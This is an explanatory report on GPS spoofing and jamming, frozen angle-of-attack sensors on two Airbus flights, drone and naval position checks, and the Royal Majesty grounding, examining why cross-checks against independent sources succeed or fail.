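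Missing terrain warnings are also among the possible effects of interference listed in *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. A crew who have heard many false warnings might recognize the next one as false, but they would have no cue that a warning was missing.

### What crews are now told to do

Much of the current guidance covers what crews should do before the signal becomes false. OPSGROUP suggests starting 45 minutes or 300 nautical miles before a known spoofing area. The crew stop the flight management computer from using GPS, turn off the inertial system's hybrid mode and set the clock to run without GPS. Many pilots wrongly believed that the first step also protected the terrain warning system, which takes its data from the GPS receiver separately.

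These steps work well where spoofing is predictable, because a map of recent events prompts the crew to act even when the cockpit looks normal. They protect less well where nobody expects spoofing, and the workgroup found that the locations of spoofing could change from day to day.

IATA recommends that crews facing interference compare the position with radio beacons, the inertial system and the view outside. It also recommends confirming the location with air traffic control before trying to fix any equipment. A crew who start with the equipment may spend several minutes on a fault message while the aircraft flies the wrong way.

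Regulators have also revised their advice. Version 1.1 of the FAA's interference guide covers pilot procedures, training and effects on aircraft, according to the US business aviation association, NBAA (2026). In an extract reproduced by RNT Foundation, the FAA warns that the effects of spoofing can be delayed and can persist after it ends. According to IATA's summary, a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) safety bulletin lists affected regions including the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the Baltic and the Arctic.

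The workgroup advises crews leaving a spoofed area to wait for about ten minutes of normal readings before using GPS again. Even then, it recommends avoiding approaches that require GPS until the crew can be certain that no false data remain. Ten minutes of normal readings cannot rule out the delayed failure caused by false orbit data.

### The New Mexico crash and the difference jamming makes

Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, a Beech C90 air ambulance hit a mountain near Lincoln, New Mexico, killing two pilots and two flight nurses. It was flying from Roswell to Ruidoso to collect a patient. The US military was jamming GPS in the area, and a notice in the crew's briefing had warned of it.

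The timeline comes from the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:00 | A pilot tells the controller that the aircraft has lost GPS and needs a heading |
| 00:01 | The controller asks a supervisor to have the jamming stopped |
| About 00:05 | The supervisor contacts the military |
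| 00:07 | The aircraft's position broadcasts return to their normal rate |
| 00:08 | The crew report "a visual on Ruidoso" from about 31 miles away and receive clearance for a visual approach |
| About 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military it can resume jamming |
| 00:15 | The aircraft hits the Capitan Mountains at about 9,950 feet |

The crew knew that GPS was missing, so they told the controller and got a heading from a source that did not rely on GPS. If the signal had been spoofed instead, they might not have known to ask for help.

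The alternatives to GPS were not easy to use, even though the crew knew it was lost. The pilot first asked for an approach that requires GPS, then switched to one that uses the instrument landing system. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS, and one of them had difficulty identifying a ground beacon. At Ruidoso, the charts did not permit either instrument approach without a local air pressure setting, and the airport's automatic weather broadcast was out of service. The NTSB has not established whether this influenced the crew's decision to land visually.

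There is no sign that the aircraft's recorded position was false. A separate tracking unit recorded GPS positions throughout the flight, and its path matched the aircraft's own broadcasts. Because two GPS records could agree and both be wrong, the wreckage provides an independent check. It lay about 250 feet from the tracker's last recorded point, which indicates that the tracker was accurate at the end of the flight.

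As of September, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause, according to Ryan's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (2026). Some other accounts go further than the evidence. The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a bulletin to flight crews, says the NTSB believes jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation capability. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary report as the first in which the agency found jamming to be a factor. The preliminary report establishes that jamming was under way and that the crew reported losing GPS, but it draws neither conclusion.

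In an Associated Press story in Newsday, an outside expert asked why a crew on a visual approach who could see the runway would fly into a mountain. The night was clear but moonless, so they may have seen the lights of the town but not an unlit ridge in front of it. Jamming could also have removed terrain information from their displays. The NTSB has not reported what the crew saw or what their displays showed.

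Jamming near this test range may protect aircraft against spoofing. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, who has taken part in tests there, told the laboratory that some of them use false GPS signals. The Army placed powerful jammers around the edge of the range so that those signals would not mislead civil aircraft. This reflects a judgement that a pilot is safer with no position than with a false one, which is often true but depends on the pilot having another way to navigate and being ready to use it.

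### Counting events that nobody noticed

Published figures on interference measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes a manager at the equipment maker Honeywell on reports to EASA. The training company FlightSafety International gives an FAA figure.

| Source | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| OPSGROUP | Spoofed flights, estimated from position broadcasts | 41,000 from 15 July to 15 August 2024 |
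| Aviation Week | Spoofing events reported by EASA | 6,000 in 2024 |
| FlightSafety International | Spoofing reports worldwide | An average of 900 a day in June 2025 |
| IATA | GPS signal losses, recorded automatically | 57.1 per 1,000 flights in 2025 (provisional) |

IATA's series, which covers the longest period, shows that GPS signal losses doubled from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then barely changed in 2025. But a receiver that accepts a false signal may not register a loss, and IATA is still developing a separate measure for spoofing. The series probably includes many spoofed flights, because jamming often precedes spoofing, but it can't show how many.

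In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar gap in monitoring. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), published in September, concluded that the FAA had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time. The FAA had also not completed formal risk assessments for seven of the eight systems GAO examined, as Ryan reported. The government accepted all nine GAO recommendations. In GAO's November post, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), officials blamed budget constraints for the lack of monitoring tools. For now, the FAA can investigate only after somebody reports an incident.

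Reports alone cannot show how often crews miss spoofing, because crews who don't notice it don't report it. The Honeywell manager said that actual events are believed to be 50 times as frequent as reported ones, which means that about 2% are reported. The result would be the same whether every crew noticed the spoofing and 2% of them reported it, or only 2% noticed and all of them reported it, though these cases imply very different things about human monitoring.

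The share of spoofing incidents that crews report may also fall as spoofing becomes familiar. Some crews told the workgroup they had stopped reporting it because they see it so often. A drop in reports could therefore mean that there is less spoofing, that crews notice less of it, or that they are less willing to report it.

Researchers could learn more by starting with flights instead of reports. They could use position broadcasts to identify spoofed flights, then examine flight recordings and radio calls to see when each crew changed their navigation source or asked a controller for help. This approach would include crews who noticed nothing. It would still miss some of the most deceptive cases, because a small, gradual shift in broadcast position would be harder to recognise than a sudden jump to another country.

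## Two airliners whose agreeing sensors were wrong

Several displays can agree on a false position because they all take it from GPS. Aircraft designers try to guard against a bad sensor by fitting several and comparing their readings. On two Airbus flights, in 2008 and 2014, that comparison failed because two of the three sensors froze at nearly the same reading. The first aircraft crashed into the Mediterranean. The second dived about 4,000 feet, and its crew needed almost an hour after levelling off to regain normal control.

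### How three sensors vote

Each sensor is a small vane on the side of the fuselage that lines up with the airflow. The sensors measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. An aircraft that slows down in level flight has to raise its nose to keep the same lift, so the angle grows. Beyond a certain angle the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

On these aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's sidestick and the control surfaces. In their usual mode, normal law, they prevent a stall. If the measured angle of attack passes a limit called alpha prot, they lower the nose. A pilot who pulls the stick fully back can raise the angle only to a second limit, alpha max, still short of a stall. If the computers lose too much data, they switch to alternate law, which keeps only some of the protections, or direct law, which has none.

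BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), by the German investigators of the 2014 flight, explains how the computers choose between the three readings:

1. They average all three.
2. If one reading differs from the average by more than a set threshold, they reject the air data unit that supplied it.
3. As long as they have not rejected unit 1 or 2, they fly the aircraft using only those two. The third serves only as a check.

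In the invented readings below, the threshold is 1.5 degrees and a stuck sensor shows 4 degrees.

| True angle | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (stuck) | 1 | 1 | 2 | The computers reject sensor 1, which is wrong |
| 1 | 4 (stuck) | 4 (stuck) | 1 | 3 | The computers reject sensor 3, the only correct one |
| 3 | 4 (stuck) | 4 (stuck) | 3 | 3.7 | The computers reject nothing and use the wrong 4 |

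If two readings agree and the third differs, the third is always twice as far from the average as the other two, whether it is right or wrong. The rule therefore identifies the reading in the minority, which is the faulty one only if sensors fail one at a time.

### XL Airways Germany 888T

XL Airways Germany had leased an Airbus A320 from Air New Zealand. On 27 November 2008, two XL Airways pilots took off from Perpignan in southern France to check the aircraft's systems before handing it back. An Air New Zealand pilot sat in the cockpit to follow the list of checks, and four other people from New Zealand were on board.

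Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without protecting the sensors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the maintenance manual requires adhesive tape over the gaps around the sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze in flight, because the sensor bodies, unlike the vanes, are not heated. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary by the French investigators, places the blockage in level flight at about 32,000 feet.

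The two sensors froze within about two minutes of each other in steady flight, and no warning appeared. Each kept its last reading, and the readings agreed because both had been correct when the sensors froze.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:44 | The aircraft takes off |
| 15:04 to 15:06 | Sensors 1 and 2 freeze at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees |
| 15:44:30 | The captain levels off at 3,000 feet and 136 knots |
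| 15:44:44 | Speed falls to 123.5 knots, the lowest a crew can normally select |
| 15:44:58 | Speed falls to 107 knots, the minimum that the protection should have maintained |
| 15:45:05 | The stall warning sounds at 99 knots, with the nose 18.6 degrees up |
| 15:46:07 | The recording ends at 340 feet |

The crew were checking the stall protection by slowing down until it activated. The Airbus manual for such flights requires this check to be done at 10,000 feet or higher, after an engineer has briefed the pilots on the minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight. But a controller had refused the crew's first request for a manoeuvre because it did not fit their flight plan, and they had been improvising since. They started the check at about 4,000 feet. When the captain asked for the speeds, the Air New Zealand pilot answered only that they should slow until the automatic protection activated.

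The captain's speed display marked the speeds at which the protections should act, but the computers had calculated those speeds from the frozen angle. The official report, quoted in Albright's case study for pilots, found that these limits were too low and fell in proportion to the airspeed. If the frozen angle put the limit at 80% of the current speed, for example, the display would mark 112 knots when the aircraft was flying at 140 and 80 knots when it was flying at 100, so the aircraft would never reach the limit by slowing down.

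The crew had sound information that did not depend on the frozen vanes. The airspeed was correct, and the list of checks gave the minimum speeds, so they could have stopped at 107 knots, seven seconds before the stall warning. A small screen for entering flight data also showed "CHECK GW", for gross weight, because one computer's estimate of the weight, based on the angle of attack, disagreed with another's, based on the take-off weight and the fuel used. This independent check had detected the fault, but the message referred to weight, so someone would have had to notice it and then work out that the sensors might be wrong. According to the official report, nobody noticed it.

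Comparing the sensor readings with the aircraft's attitude would have exposed the fault more directly. In level flight, the angle of attack equals the angle of the nose above the horizon. When the stall warning sounded, the aircraft was flying nearly level with its nose 18.6 degrees up, while two sensors were still stuck near 4 degrees. A pilots' forum thread, *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes*, quotes a procedure from the official report in which crews make this comparison at a steady speed before any low-speed check. One contributor objected that this crew did not have the procedure, and contributors disagreed about whether an A320 crew could display the third sensor's value.

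The crew made an omission error, a form of automation bias. They missed the approaching stall because the protection did not act, although the written speeds were available to them. Their task made this error especially easy to make, because anyone who tests a protection by waiting for it to act needs another signal for when to stop. The Airbus manual requires crews to plan for the system to fail the test and to decide beforehand how they would end the test.

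The stall warning came from sensor 3, which was working. The captain responded as pilots learn to, with full power and the nose down. But while the aircraft was slowing, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal tail surface to its full nose-up position. The flight controls then changed to direct law, in which a pilot has to adjust the trim by hand. The displays showed a message to do this, but nobody did. The engines' thrust pushed the nose up further, to 57 degrees. The aircraft stalled again and hit the sea 62 seconds after the first warning, killing all seven people on board.

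### Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 left Bilbao for Munich in rain with 109 people on board. As it climbed through about 19,500 feet, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving. The BFU's account of the flight gives their readings as 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, while Airbus's analysis in the same report puts both at about 4.5. Airbus blamed freezing. A later examination found no damage to the sensors and no contamination.

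The frozen reading of 4.5 degrees was harmless at first. But alpha prot falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so it dropped towards that reading as the aircraft climbed and accelerated. The captain noticed that the band marking the protection on the speed display was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot slowed the climb to let the aircraft accelerate, which was a sensible response to a display showing too little speed. This made the problem worse, because the higher speed lowered alpha prot further.

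At 08:03:52 local time, near 31,000 feet, the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot. The limit was then 4.2 degrees, 0.3 degrees below the false reading, so the computers immediately began to lower the nose. Lowering the nose normally brings the measured angle back down to the limit, but the vanes were frozen and the reading could not fall, so the computers kept pushing the nose down.

The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds, the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. By 08:05:20 the aircraft was level at about 27,000 feet, but the captain had to hold the stick about two thirds of the way back to keep it level. That stick position presumably commanded an angle of attack close to the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees. At a higher speed, alpha max could also have fallen below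 the frozen reading. Airbus later warned crews that in such a case even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the descent.

Pen Test Partners, a security testing company, describes the case as two stuck sensors causing the system to discard the valid one, but the system did so only at 08:04:54, about a minute after the dive began. Until then, the computers had all three readings and used the two wrong ones to control the aircraft, as in the last row of the invented example.

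### Finding the wrong sensors

The Lufthansa crew first confirmed that the airspeed was right by comparing it with a table of the speeds expected for given engine power and nose angles. They then searched their handbook but found no procedure that fitted. Resetting two of the flight control computers did not help.

The aircraft's fault system displayed a failure message for sensor 3, the only one that worked. Technicians on the ground suggested looking up the three angles and, if necessary, switching off air data unit 3. The crew switched it off at 08:36. Nothing changed, because the computers had already stopped using that unit, and the crew switched it back on. The message was wrong, but the crew's response to it was easy to reverse, and its lack of effect was evidence that the problem lay elsewhere.

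At 08:52, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen and suggested switching off both sensors' units. Five minutes later, they added that switching off unit 2 alone might be enough. The crew did so at 08:59. The controls went into alternate law, the captain no longer had to pull, and the autopilot worked again. The plane landed safely in Munich at 09:49.

The aircraft had automatically sent all three angles to the ground at 08:11, so the technicians had the evidence for 41 minutes before they suggested the right cause. The crew could wait because they were level and in control, but the people on the XL Airways flight had 62 seconds.

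Unit 1 was still sending a false, frozen angle, but switching off unit 2 left the computers with too few accepted units to run the stall protection, so that angle could no longer push the nose down. The crew left only one unit off, because the computers had already rejected another, although the opening summary of *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, an article on the incident, gives the impression that they had to disable two.

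A flight manual revision in a directive from EASA (2012) had already given crews of certain aircraft in the same family a remedy. It told pilots to keep one air data unit on and switch off two if the nose dropped uncontrollably even with the stick pulled fully back. A month after the Lufthansa incident, EASA made a similar procedure compulsory for the whole family. Pilots can follow it without knowing which sensors are wrong.

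The forum contributors disagreed about whether the aircraft should warn a crew when one sensor differs from the other two. One wanted a plain message that the sensors disagree. Another replied that the odd one is most likely faulty, so a warning that required no action would only bother crews on ordinary flights. That is reasonable if sensors fail independently. But a message that the sensors disagree doesn't specify which is faulty, whereas the message on the Lufthansa flight directed the crew and the technicians to the wrong sensor.

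EASA's *Navigation*, a directive for the whole aircraft family, and a rule published by the US Department of Transportation both required airlines to replace certain angle of attack sensors. The software may have changed too. In a forum discussion that Rocket3837 (2023) started, an anonymous pilot writes that newer versions compare each sensor with the load factor, which indicates how hard the wings are lifting. If the wings suddenly lift harder at the same speed, the angle of attack must have risen, so a vane that has not moved is probably stuck. This check can catch two vanes frozen at the same angle because ice in the vanes does not affect the load measurement.

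### One cause that reaches several sensors

The frozen angle was too low for the slow A320, so the protection failed to act when it was needed, and nothing alerted the XL Airways crew until the stall warning. The Lufthansa crew knew at once that something was wrong, because the frozen angle was too high for their fast A321 and the protection acted when there was no danger.

In both cases the designers had provided redundancy by fitting spare sensors in case one failed. Redundancy protects well against unrelated faults. Suppose each sensor sticks on 1 flight in 100,000. If the faults are unrelated, two of the three will stick on the same flight about 3 times in 10 billion. But if careless washing or heavy icing freezes two together on 1 flight in 10 million, double failures are more than 300 times as common. Engineers call this kind of shared fault a common-cause failure. Counting how often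 single sensors stick would not reveal the danger, which depends on how often they stick together.

Sensors that fail from a common cause can still disagree. Lacagnina's *Sustained Stall* describes an airliner crash in which blockages in the tubes that measure airspeed made the speed readings unreliable. The computers rejected the data and disconnected the autopilot, so the crew knew that they had lost reliable airspeed. They still failed to carry out the checklist, and then stalled the aircraft. The Japan Transport Safety Board investigated a milder case, in which ice probably caused both pilots' airspeed displays to fail temporarily at 37,000 feet. That aircraft landed without injuries.

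An attacker who can falsify two of three readings can cause the same failure as the ice. If the two false readings agree, the system will treat the correct sensor as the faulty one. With five sensors, the attacker would have to falsify three. That is an obstacle if each sensor needs a separate attack, but not if all five receive their data or software by a route the attacker controls.

These cases are only partly comparable to an attack, because nobody was trying to deceive the crews. Ice held the readings still through large changes in speed and altitude, so anyone who watched them for a few minutes would have noticed the fault. An attacker could make false readings rise and fall convincingly. Ice also did not affect the airspeed, the fuel figures or the third sensor, but an attacker who understood the aircraft might falsify some of those too. However, the vanes are mechanical parts on the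 outside of an aircraft, and neither case is evidence that anyone could tamper with them remotely.

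## Drone operators and ship crews who check a position by eye

The computers on the two Airbuses could compare the three vanes only with each other. A person who can see the ground can compare the view with a map. Runway lights gave airline pilots a similar check on a false glideslope, but only near the end of the approach. Drone operators and ship crews can often make this check much earlier, although they have to interpret what they see.

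### Comparing a drone's camera with the map

Someone who supervises several drones usually sees them as symbols on a map, each placed at the drone's GPS position. If an attacker spoofs the GPS, the symbol can stay on the planned route while the drone flies somewhere else. The drone's camera still shows the ground where the drone actually is, so the operator can check the map against the video unless the attacker has falsified that too.

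Researchers at Duke University built a simulator that reproduces this mismatch and lets them set when an attack begins, how stealthy it is and whether the drone gives a warning. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, by Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, describes an experiment on the simulator with 36 participants. Each participant supervised a group of drones on two missions, one with a high workload and one with a low one. They sent the drones to targets, changed routes when necessary and completed a visual task through the camera at each target.

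At random moments, the simulator prompted participants to check a drone's position. They opened the camera feed, compared it with the map and reported whether the position was correct. They made 641 of these checks, about 18 each.

| What participants compared | Share of checks | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

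About 17% of the answers were wrong, counting both missed attacks, which leave a drone flying off course, and false alarms, which could lead an operator to abandon a working drone.

*Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018) reports that participants detected attacks with a success rate above 80% in 65% of sessions, and that 17% of participants lost at least one drone because of an incorrect decision about an attack. These percentages fit 47 of 72 missions and 6 of 36 people, so the two papers probably describe the same experiment. Zhu and colleagues consider the results promising, but the success rate was 80% or lower in about a third of sessions, even though the simulator indicated when to look and which drone to check. The figure for lost drones does not separate missed attacks from false alarms.

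As with warnings to pilots, false alarms would far outnumber true ones if attacks were rare. Suppose operators are wrong 17% of the time, whether or not a drone is spoofed, and 1 check in 50 involves a spoofed drone. In 1,000 checks, they would catch about 17 of the 20 spoofed drones but raise about 167 false alarms. If they acted only when a second check at another point on the route also failed, and errors on the two checks were unrelated, they would catch about 14 and raise about 28 false alarms. An operator who sees a mismatch should therefore usually check again before abandoning the drone.

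### No clearly better way of looking

Participants made the fewest errors when they compared road patterns, but that is weak evidence that comparing roads is the best method. The percentages work out to 57 errors in 380 checks by road pattern and 52 errors in 261 checks by the other two methods. If every check were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, but each person made many checks, so the real uncertainty is greater. Participants also chose their own method, and they may have used roads mostly in places that were easy to recognise anyway.

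Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, analysed operators' strategies using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers unobserved stages of a task from a sequence of observed actions. They found two dominant strategies, but neither produced significantly more correct detections. The Duke results therefore give little reason to train operators in one particular strategy.

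### Choosing when to ask the operator

How hard a position is to check also depends on the place. A false position in a suburb is easy to detect if the camera shows a lake, but hard to detect if the camera shows another suburb. Elfar and colleagues used this difference to work out when a system should ask the operator to check.

The model is a game between a drone and an attacker on a map divided into squares. On each turn, the drone heads for one of the eight neighbouring squares. The attacker can turn the move by up to 45 degrees either way, because a larger change might set off an automatic detector. A drone heading north may therefore go northwest, north or northeast. After one move it could be in any of three squares, and after three moves in any of seven, but its navigation system still registers a course due north.

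Another input to the model is the chance that an operator will answer correctly for each pair of reported and true positions. To estimate it, the researchers asked people to rate how similar 100 pairs of locations looked, then trained a statistical model to predict the ratings from terrain, roads and landmarks. If two different places have a predicted similarity of 0.3, for example, the operator's modeled chance of noticing the difference is 70%.

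Software then searches for the route and check time that give the best chance of a correct answer under the worst attack. In the test case, that guaranteed chance fell the longer the drone flew without a check. A longer flight gives the attacker more places to send the drone, so one of them is more likely to resemble the reported position, even though a larger error should be easier to see.

The best time to check also depends on the route, because the drone has to avoid hazards even if it is off course. On a map of 10 by 10 squares, a check after six moves was a good compromise. It required a shorter detour than a check slightly earlier or later, and the chance of a correct answer was close to the chance after seven or eight moves. The drone needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target against the worst attack.

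The model leaves out the operator's skill and workload. It also assumes that a wrong answer leaves the drone's believed position unchanged, so a false alarm has no consequence beyond the failed check. A correct answer is assumed to restore the true position, but participants in the experiment only had to report whether the two positions matched, which is easier than locating a spoofed drone.

Elfar and colleagues asked people which of two images was less likely to be confused with the target. One image showed a place that a diverted drone could reach only from the shortest route, and the other showed a place that it could reach only from the safest route. People with enough time tended to choose the place reachable from the safest route, as the model predicted. Another group showed no clear preference and said they had not had time to inspect both images, so a system that requires a check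 also has to leave the operator enough time to make it. The study did not test whether operators detect more attacks when they follow the calculated schedule.

### Six navy teams and a false position

On a naval ship, several people share the work of checking the position. In the Portuguese navy, the navigator first reports whether the ship is on its route, how far it is from the next turn and where the nearest hazard is. The radar operator, the person plotting the chart and the operator of the electronic chart then report in turn. They repeat this cycle about every three minutes. Navy doctrine allows satellite navigation but does not depend on it.

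Castro (2022), in *PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions*, tested six teams, 42 people in total, in a ship navigation simulator. Each team steered a ship into Lisbon, a port they knew well. The satellite position was correct on the first leg. On the second leg, the experimenters shifted it 600 metres west, and they simulated jamming for the rest of the exercise. The teams could still take visual fixes by measuring the directions of known marks on shore and finding where the lines crossed on the chart.

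Five teams detected the spoofing within three minutes. The sixth took nine minutes and reported the false position throughout the leg. These times are weak evidence of whether teams notice a false position unprompted, because several alarms sounded. The alarms also gave clues to the cause, but the electronic chart operators reported only a general position error, and most did not use the clues to investigate.

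The teams differed more in what they did next. Only two kept taking visual fixes on the electronic chart throughout the exercise. The others took fewer, stopped, or had hardly taken any from the start, and some operators left the electronic chart to help with other tasks. The two teams that continued were the only ones to do better than average on every measure of how closely they followed the route. Across all teams, the average distance from the route rose by 60% to 80% during the disruptions but was still fairly small.

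Visual fixes may well have helped, but six teams are too few to show that they did. If fixes had no effect, the two teams that kept taking them would still be the two best performers by chance 1 time in 15. Castro also compared more than a dozen other factors with performance, so at least one such match was likely by chance. The two teams had also completed a full training programme only two months earlier, while the average gap for all six was more than two and a half years. Recent training could explain both the fixes and the good steering.

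The results on procedure have similar problems. Castro and navy specialists drew up a checklist of actions to take after a disruption, and the teams had not seen this checklist. The two best teams carried out the most actions. But some items credited teams for detecting the disruption and changing the position source, so the checklist partly measured how well they dealt with the disruption. Navy evaluators scored the teams' ordinary procedures in only two of the six sessions.

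In the main experiment, trust did not explain which teams did well. The electronic chart operators all rated their general trust in automation between 4 and 4.5 out of 5. An earlier trial with three teams of naval cadets had suggested a link, since the best team trusted the equipment least and the worst trusted it most.

In a questionnaire, all the teams correctly identified two systems for tracking other ships as dependent on satellite navigation, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Yet several teams kept trusting information from these systems during the spoofing. Some teams made the opposite mistake and distrusted the bridge equipment in general, including the radar, which can measure the distance to the shore without satellites.

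One of the cadet teams never noticed the spoofing. It completed more full report cycles than any other team because it had no reason to leave out the electronic chart. An inspector who counted completed reports would have rated this team's checking the most thorough, although its reports included a false position.

### The Royal Majesty's hourly plots

The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* also checked their position regularly against a false source. The ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, Massachusetts, at 22:25 on 10 June 1995. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

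The cause was a loose cable, not an attack. At about 12:52 the day before, less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the receiver lost the signal from its GPS antenna. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading since the last known one, and did not allow for the wind and current pushing the ship west. The receiver kept sending positions to the autopilot under the GPS label, and the autopilot did not recognise the code that marked them as invalid, so the effect was the same as spoofing.

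The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps and showed "SOL" and "DR" on its small screen. The officers knew what the abbreviations meant, but none noticed them in the more than 33 hours before the grounding.

Two routine checks failed because they shared a source with the false position. The autopilot calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and would have sounded an alarm if the result differed from the GPS receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But the receiver's position was calculated from the same compass and speed readings, so the two agreed. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the receiver.

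The ship also had Loran-C, an independent navigation system that used radio stations on land. It showed the correct position at the grounding site, and investigators found no sign that it had failed earlier. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found the Loran-C position about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This account is hard to believe, because a steady drift would have put the ship 14 or 15 miles west of its GPS position by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

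### A buoy that seemed to confirm the position

The ship's master, or captain, asked for a check that could have exposed the error. At about 16:45, the master telephoned the chief officer to ask when the ship would reach the BA buoy, which marked the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The chief officer estimated about two and a half hours, and the master asked for a call when the buoy came into sight. At 17:30, the master came to the bridge and asked again.

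At about 18:45, an object appeared on the radar 7 miles away. It was roughly where the chief officer expected the buoy to be and coincided with the buoy's symbol on the radar map. The ship passed it at a distance of 1.5 miles, but glare from the setting sun kept the chief officer from seeing what it was. When the master asked a third time, at about 19:30, the chief officer replied that they had passed the buoy. The master asked whether it had shown up on radar, but not whether anyone had seen it.

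The NTSB concluded that the object was probably the AR buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The radar had detected a real object, but the chief officer used the false position to identify it as the BA buoy, and the match then seemed to confirm that position. Both buoys had yellow lights, but the BA buoy flashed four times every 20 seconds and the AR buoy flashed every 2.5 seconds. If the master had asked for the flash pattern, the chief officer would have had to look for it or admit that he could not see it in the glare.

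The second officer took over at 20:00 and received several more clues.

| Time | Clue | The second officer's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 20:30 | A lookout reported a yellow light to the left | Acknowledged the report but took no action |
| Shortly afterwards | Both lookouts reported high red lights to the left, which were on Nantucket | Acknowledged the report but took no action |
| By about 21:45 | The next buoy, BB, had not appeared | Told the master that it had |
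| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | Acknowledged the report but took no action |

The second officer later explained the false report about the BB buoy by saying that the GPS showed the ship on its track and the radar might have missed the buoy. The officer used the GPS position to explain away the missing buoy, which was evidence against that position.

A radio call from another vessel could fail for the same reason. At about 20:42, a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position close to the *Royal Majesty*'s true one. The NTSB could not establish whether the second officer heard the call, but considered it reasonable for him not to respond. The call did not sound urgent, and the position it gave was about 17 miles from where he believed the ship to be, so it would have seemed to be for another vessel.

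The crew had also disabled or limited other checks. The depth alarm normally sounded when there was less than 3 metres of water under the ship, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero. The NTSB estimates that the normal setting might have alerted the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding. The second officer had also reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which kept Nantucket off the screen. When the ship swerved unexpectedly at about 22:20, the master ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar at the longer range and saw the island less than 10 miles away. The ship ran aground before it could turn.

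The master tried to make sure the officers looked outside, but relied on their answers and on the same false map. The lookouts told only the second officer what they saw, and nobody told the master about the lights. Having several people on the bridge did not help because one person could dismiss what the others had seen.

### What makes a visual check work

A visual check seems most likely to work if someone has to do it at a particular time, it answers a clear yes-or-no question, and the person has not already settled on an answer. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

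The Duke experiment supports giving someone the task of checking by eye. Operators who received specific requests answered about 83% of them correctly, even while supervising several drones. But the researchers did not compare them with operators who had to decide for themselves when to look, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The *Royal Majesty* case also shows that assigning a check is not enough, since the master asked about the BA buoy three times.

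None of these studies tested different questions, so the value of a yes-or-no question is an inference. The Duke operators and the ship's officers both had to answer one, with very different results. A drone operator had to compare the camera with the map to give an informed answer, while the chief officer could say that the ship had passed the buoy without having seen it. The wording probably matters less than whether the person needs the independent source to answer.

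The idea that people should look before settling on an answer is also an inference, mainly from the *Royal Majesty*. Both officers interpreted what they saw, or failed to see, by assuming the map was right. But the Duke operators could see the reported position on the map before they checked, and they usually judged it correctly. Seeing the system's answer first may therefore do little harm if the person has been told it could be wrong. In the Portuguese procedure, the navigator reports before the electronic chart operator, but one team still took nine minutes to detect the false position.

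Researchers could use the Duke simulator to test whether the order matters. Before seeing the drone's reported position, half of the operators would mark on a blank map where they thought the camera was. The other half would see the reported position first. If settling on an answer too early is the problem, the first group should miss fewer attacks without raising more false alarms.

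## When a second source helps, and what this predicts for AI

A check catches false data only if the person makes the check (probability v), the source they check against is independent and doesn't carry the same false data (i), and they notice that the two sources disagree (d). The chance of catching the false data is therefore v × i × d.

Each chance applies only when the earlier steps went right, so d covers only people who have already looked at a separate source. The three values should also come from the same people doing the same task, because someone in a hurry may check less often, pick the nearest display and read it carelessly. A value from a calm laboratory could therefore be far too high for a busy hospital.

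### How much more looking can achieve

Suppose a person checks 40% of the time and notices 90% of the discrepancies that a separate source reveals. The table shows the chance of catching false data after one opportunity to check and after ten, assuming that the opportunities are independent and that the second source is either separate throughout or shared throughout.

| Chance that the check is independent (i) | Caught after one opportunity | Caught after ten |
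|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With more opportunities, the chance of catching the false data approaches i but never exceeds it. Copying the faulty receiver's position every five minutes instead of every hour would not have helped the officers of the *Royal Majesty*.

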